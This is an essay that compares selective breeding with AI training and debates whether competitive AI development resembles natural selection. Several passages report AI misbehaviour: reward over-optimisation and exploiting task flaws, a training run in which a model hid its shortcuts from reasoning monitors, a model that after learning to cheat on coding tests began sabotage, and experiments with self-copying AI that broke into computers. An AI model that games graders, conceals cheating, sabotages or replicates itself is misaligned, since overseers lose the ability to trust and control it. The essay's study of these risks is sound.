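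Pope explains the human case differently. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in the population's genes. Human culture removed that bottleneck by letting each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. Gradient training has no such bottleneck, because what the model learns at each step goes directly into its parameters. Developers also train models on the accumulated writing of human culture from the start.

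Passing on more of what is known can greatly increase a population's knowledge, even if each generation is no better at making discoveries. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share *f* of everything it knows. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − *f*) units, which is 2 units when *f* is 50% and 100 units when it is 99%. Many animals also learn from one another, so culture did not begin with humans, but a gradual improvement in how reliably people passed on knowledge could have produced a very large jump in how much they knew.

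This calculation supports Pope's explanation of the human case, but it also suggests a good reply for Soares. AI agents now work out a great deal while doing a task, and most of it does not enter their parameters. If developers found a reliable way to keep it, AI might improve suddenly for much the same reason that humans did. Pope's best answer is that developers already keep the most valuable results as code, notes and training data, so AI has much less left to gain than animals that lost nearly everything they had learned when they died.

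*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the broader claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI. It argues that a historical case can still be evidence after we have explained it, and that dismissing every explained case would rule out most arguments from precedent. This is a fair criticism of Pope's title. But a precedent is weaker evidence when its likely cause is mostly absent from the new case, and Pope gives good reason to think this is true of AI.

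Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly if AI systems did much of the research on their successors, or looked for new training data that would make them more capable. Either would be the kind of feedback that *k* describes. Its strength would depend on what happens in today's laboratories, not on human prehistory.

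## What else changes when one trait is selected, in animals and in AI

Milk yield, loss on a text and scores on a coding test are easy to measure, but each leaves out something people want. A breeder or developer who selects strongly on one of them also changes traits that nobody is measuring, sometimes for the worse.

### The correlated response

Many genes affect more than one trait. The genetic correlation, written $r_g$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely breeding values for two traits rise and fall together. If a breeder selects only on trait *x*, trait *y* changes in one generation by

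$$CR_y = i\,h_x\,h_y\,r_g\,\sigma_y$$

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of *y* among the animals. The formula extends the breeder's equation to a second trait. Selection raises breeding values for *x* by $i h_x$ times their standard deviation. Multiplying $i h_x$ by $r_g$ gives the change in breeding values for *y*, also in standard deviations, and multiplying by $h_y\sigma_y$ converts that change into the units of *y*.

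Take the dairy herd from the earlier examples, where the breeder keeps the top 10% for milk (*i* = 1.755) and milk yield has a heritability of 0.25. Suppose that half of all first inseminations lead to pregnancy, which gives this yes-or-no trait a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Suppose also that its heritability is 0.04 and its genetic correlation with milk yield is −0.3. The response is then

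$$1.755 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-0.3) \times 50 = -2.6$$

Milk yield rises by 439 kg per generation, and the pregnancy rate falls by 2.6 percentage points.

With a negative correlation of this size, the breeder can still avoid the loss in fertility, because some cows have good breeding values for both traits. A breeder who knew every cow's true breeding values could hold fertility constant and still get 95% of the original gain in milk ($\sqrt{1-r_g^2}$). In practice, fertility has a heritability of only 0.04, so a cow's own pregnancies are very weak evidence about her genes, and the breeder needs records from many relatives to estimate her breeding value.

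### Cows, broilers and caged hens

For most of the twentieth century, American dairy breeders did not select for fertility. In New York herds, the share of cows that conceived at first insemination fell from about 65% in 1951 to 40% in 1996. Larger herds and changes in management probably contributed. But the conception rate hardly changed in heifers, which do not yet produce milk, so the demands of high milk production are probably part of the cause.

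The US added daughters' pregnancy rates to its genetic evaluations in 2003. In 2016, Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported that genetic merit for fertility began improving rapidly after genomic selection arrived, while milk yield kept rising. Genetic markers helped most with traits of low heritability, which breeders had found hardest to judge.

Broilers had similar problems with their legs and hearts. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that of 51,000 British broilers assessed at about 40 days of age, more than 27% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. In 2009, Carl Schmidt and colleagues compared a modern broiler with a strain that breeders had not selected since the 1950s. At five weeks, breast muscle made up 18% of the modern bird's weight and 9% of the older bird's, but the modern bird's heart grew more slowly than the rest of its body after the second week. When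 the heart and lungs cannot supply enough oxygen for such fast growth, fluid can collect in the abdomen, a condition called ascites that is often fatal.

Feed, lighting and crowding also affect how well broilers walk, so genes do not explain all of the lameness. Breeding companies have since selected for leg health as well as weight. In 2012, Dinka Kapell and colleagues analysed 25 years of one company's records and found that leg disorders had become less common, even though genes that increased body weight also tended to increase the risk of leg disorders.

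*Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* (Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) describes two lines of chickens that researchers in Virginia started from the same stock in 1957 and selected only for body weight. Each year they bred from the heaviest eight-week-old birds in one line and the lightest in the other. After 53 generations, the heavy birds weighed 12 times as much as the light ones. The light line had stopped getting lighter after about 25 generations, because further weight loss made the birds less able to survive and reproduce.

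The researchers also stopped selecting in a branch of each line. Over the next nine generations, genetic diversity fell somewhat faster in these branches than in the lines still under selection. Pettersson and colleagues think natural selection was removing gene versions that had changed weight but reduced general fitness. That would be direct evidence that selecting for weight had done hidden harm, but the difference in how fast diversity fell was small compared with its uncertainty, especially in the light line.

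Breeders of laying hens can select for the right trait, egg production, but measure it per hen instead of per cage. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs a year than average, but injures her eight cagemates so that each lays 3 fewer. Her cage produces 14 fewer eggs in total, so a breeder who compares whole cages will reject her, but one who picks the best individual layers will choose her.

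In a study published in 1996, William Muir housed hens from the same family together, nine to a cage with untrimmed beaks, and selected or rejected each family as a group. Within a few generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because more hens survived.

Muir and James Craig also compared these birds with a commercial strain that breeders had selected for individual performance. In cages of 12, about 89% of the commercial hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected ones. The commercial strain had a different ancestry, so the difference in deaths can't be attributed to the selection method alone. Muir's later experiment with Japanese quail was a cleaner comparison. Selecting birds on their own merit for weight increased deaths without raising weight,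 whereas selection that also counted each bird's effect on its cagemates raised weight and reduced deaths.

### Reward over-optimisation

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then raises the predicted rating. At first the answers usually improve, but with enough training the language model can find answers that get high predicted ratings but that people do not rate highly. This is called reward over-optimisation.

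Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Collecting human ratings for every test would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its ratings. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked them with the large one.

The simplest method they tested writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. Its distance from the original model, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the selection has changed the probabilities of different answers. The divergence equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The true rating, as judged by the large model, followed the curve

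$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly errors in the smaller model take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true rating peaks at 1.0 when *n* is about 150. It falls to 0.75 when *n* is about 22,000, and returns to zero when *n* is about 24 million. At that point, the selected answer is no better than an unselected one, although its predicted rating is higher than ever. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models, and more data to train them, put off the decline.

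Later work found the problem in other forms of training. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues showed that averaging several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, because the models make some of the same errors. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. The problem also persists when a program, rather than a reward model, grades the answers. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes current models substantially more likely to exploit flaws in a task, and instructions against doing so reduce this behaviour but do not eliminate it.

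Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where training on one measure made another less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less during training, as measured by how often it used related terms. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

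In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single pair of runs. The penalized model was probably cheating more, but anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

### Where the likeness to genetic correlation holds and where it fails

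A network's behaviours share parameters, much as an animal's traits share genes. Let $U_x$ be the performance that developers train and $U_y$ some other behaviour. A small gradient step on the first changes the second by about

$$\Delta U_y \approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla U_x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla U_y\rVert\cos\phi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine has the same role as the genetic correlation. If it is negative, improving one behaviour makes the other worse, and if it is zero, a small step leaves the other unchanged.

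These side effects, which breeders call correlated responses, can extend well beyond the selected trait. In one set of experiments, researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though training had never rewarded either behaviour.

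But the genetic formula cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. If a score and the true value are both normally distributed and positively correlated, stricter selection on the score always raises the average true value, though by less than it raises the score. The decline requires something else, such as a few answers whose scores are far too high. In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that when such extreme errors are common enough, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high score with no real improvement, even if training penalises it for moving away from the original model. Breeders rarely have this problem, because measurements such as a chicken's weight don't contain errors that large.

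Directed variation makes the problem worse. A breeder can choose only among the birds in the flock, and a bird that would score well because of a flaw in the breeder's records is no more likely to hatch than any other. A gradient points towards whatever raises the score, so if a model has started to exploit a flaw in the scoring, the gradient points towards exploiting it more.

Correlations between traits can also change much faster in training than in breeding. A herd's genetic correlations depend on which gene versions it carries, so they usually change over generations. At the start of Google's run, taking shortcuts and mentioning them usually went together, but that single run weakened the connection considerably.

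A model's behaviour can also depend on information about how it will be graded. *Why do models task game* reports that how likely DeepSeek v4 Pro was to exploit a task depended on its apparent beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. In the coding experiments, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other bad behaviour, although the model still cheated. Breeders cannot use instructions to change the genetic correlation between egg production and aggression in hens.

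Developers have one clear advantage over breeders. If training damages a model, they can return to a copy saved before the damage. A breeder who has lost a gene version from a closed flock has to find it in another flock or wait for a new mutation.

### Whether competition makes AI development natural selection

Developers choose which models to train further and release, but they do so under pressure from competitors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this pressure amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will tend to earn more. Other companies will then copy it, even if none of them wants selfish AI.

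Boudry and Friederich reply that selection favours selfishness only when nobody controls it. Natural selection usually favours animals that protect themselves and take resources, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and often kill or refuse to breed from those that bite. The philosophers consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are domesticated, since a model doesn't produce its own successor and companies decide which models to release.

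A domesticated animal or AI system is not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Safety therefore depends on what the selectors want and whether competition lets them select for it. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that safety can improve under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set strict standards.

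This example counters the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it depends on customers noticing the danger and suffering much of the harm themselves. In Hendrycks's example, the company profits from its agent's hidden crimes while other people are harmed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder than regulating aircraft, since AI has many more uses and its developers understand it less well.

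In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between the two. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves and compete in an open environment. They expect selfishness mainly in the ecosystem scenario, but warn that the breeder scenario could turn into it.

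### Claims about speed

Hendrycks argues that AI could evolve quickly because developers can copy and edit a program in moments, so a human lifetime might contain millions or billions of AI generations. A billion generations in 80 years would mean one every 2.5 seconds. Copying may be that fast, but selection also requires testing which copies are better. If the trait is how well an agent completes a day's work, testing a generation takes about a day, and 80 years contain only about 29,000 days. Cattle breeders had the same problem when they had to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before they could judge the bull.

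The *PNAS* paper relies less on the number of generations. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from one author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two other reasons. AI systems can inherit acquired traits, because copying a model's parameters copies everything it has learned in training. They can also improve by design, without a useful mutation having to arise first.

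A third reason is that AI systems can share parts. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from distant relatives. In the paper's scenario, a language model works out which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then finds code that provides them.

Developers already use all three advantages, but each has limits. Code and training methods are easy to combine, but the parameters of two differently designed models usually do not fit together. Designed changes often fail, so they still need testing. These advantages support the claim that AI *can* improve faster than organisms evolve, but they do not give a rate.

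The speed of improvement doesn't determine whether the result will be selfish. Faster breeding gives breeders more of the trait they select, along with its side effects, in less time. A slow process can still produce selfish organisms if nobody controls it, as natural selection did. When systems share parts, this may even weaken the case that natural selection applies to them. Boudry and Friederich argue that when unrelated systems constantly exchange improvements, there are no longer separate lineages for selection to act on.

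### Claims about direction

The *PNAS* paper's main argument about direction is in effect a claim about a correlated response. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for large ears, traits that don't help an organism escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or evade their control. If capability and controllability have a strong negative correlation, selecting for capability will reduce controllability.

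Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that being more capable does not make an AI want to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than before. Boudry also cites evidence that newer language models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The chess example shows the correlation is not universal, but a chess program can only choose moves, so greater skill gives it no new way to evade anyone. The alignment scores are more relevant, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers use such tests to decide what to change and because the model in Google's run scored better on one measure of honesty while hiding more of its shortcuts.

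*Domesticated, not feral*, a letter published in *PNAS* in July 2026, is a short version of Boudry's argument. It agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but calls the original paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Boudry's longer essay notes that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, people set the tests that decide which versions do well.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers don't fully understand how a complex model works, so they have to judge it by its behaviour and can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A model that passes 10,000 tests without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

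Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They say evolution did not produce this ability, but the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. That would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete long enough for the better copiers to spread. Müller and colleagues argue that the stakes justify strict regulation before anyone knows how likely this is.

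In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry replies that such precaution can itself do harm, and gives opposition to nuclear energy as an example of caution that caused more deaths than it prevented. AI models are opaque, but breeders also selected animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. Boudry accepts that selecting without understanding the internal workings carries risks, but does not think it makes selection blind.

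Boudry also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false eyespots help it leave descendants, but whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. This distinction is reasonable for a model whose parameters no longer change, but less convincing for training. Behaviour that fools the grader during training earns a higher score and becomes more common, even if the model has no wish to survive.

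The two sides agree most about AI systems that reproduce outside human control. Imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those hardest to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10 copies out of a million can evade a clean-up that destroys 99.9% of the others. The evaders make up about 1% of the survivors after one clean-up and about 90% after two.

Boudry expects defenders to adapt too, as they have against computer viruses, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That record is somewhat reassuring, but no computer virus has been able to plan or do research. Boudry still supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), argues that regulators also need a measurable test of when a system can evolve well enough to require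 such controls.
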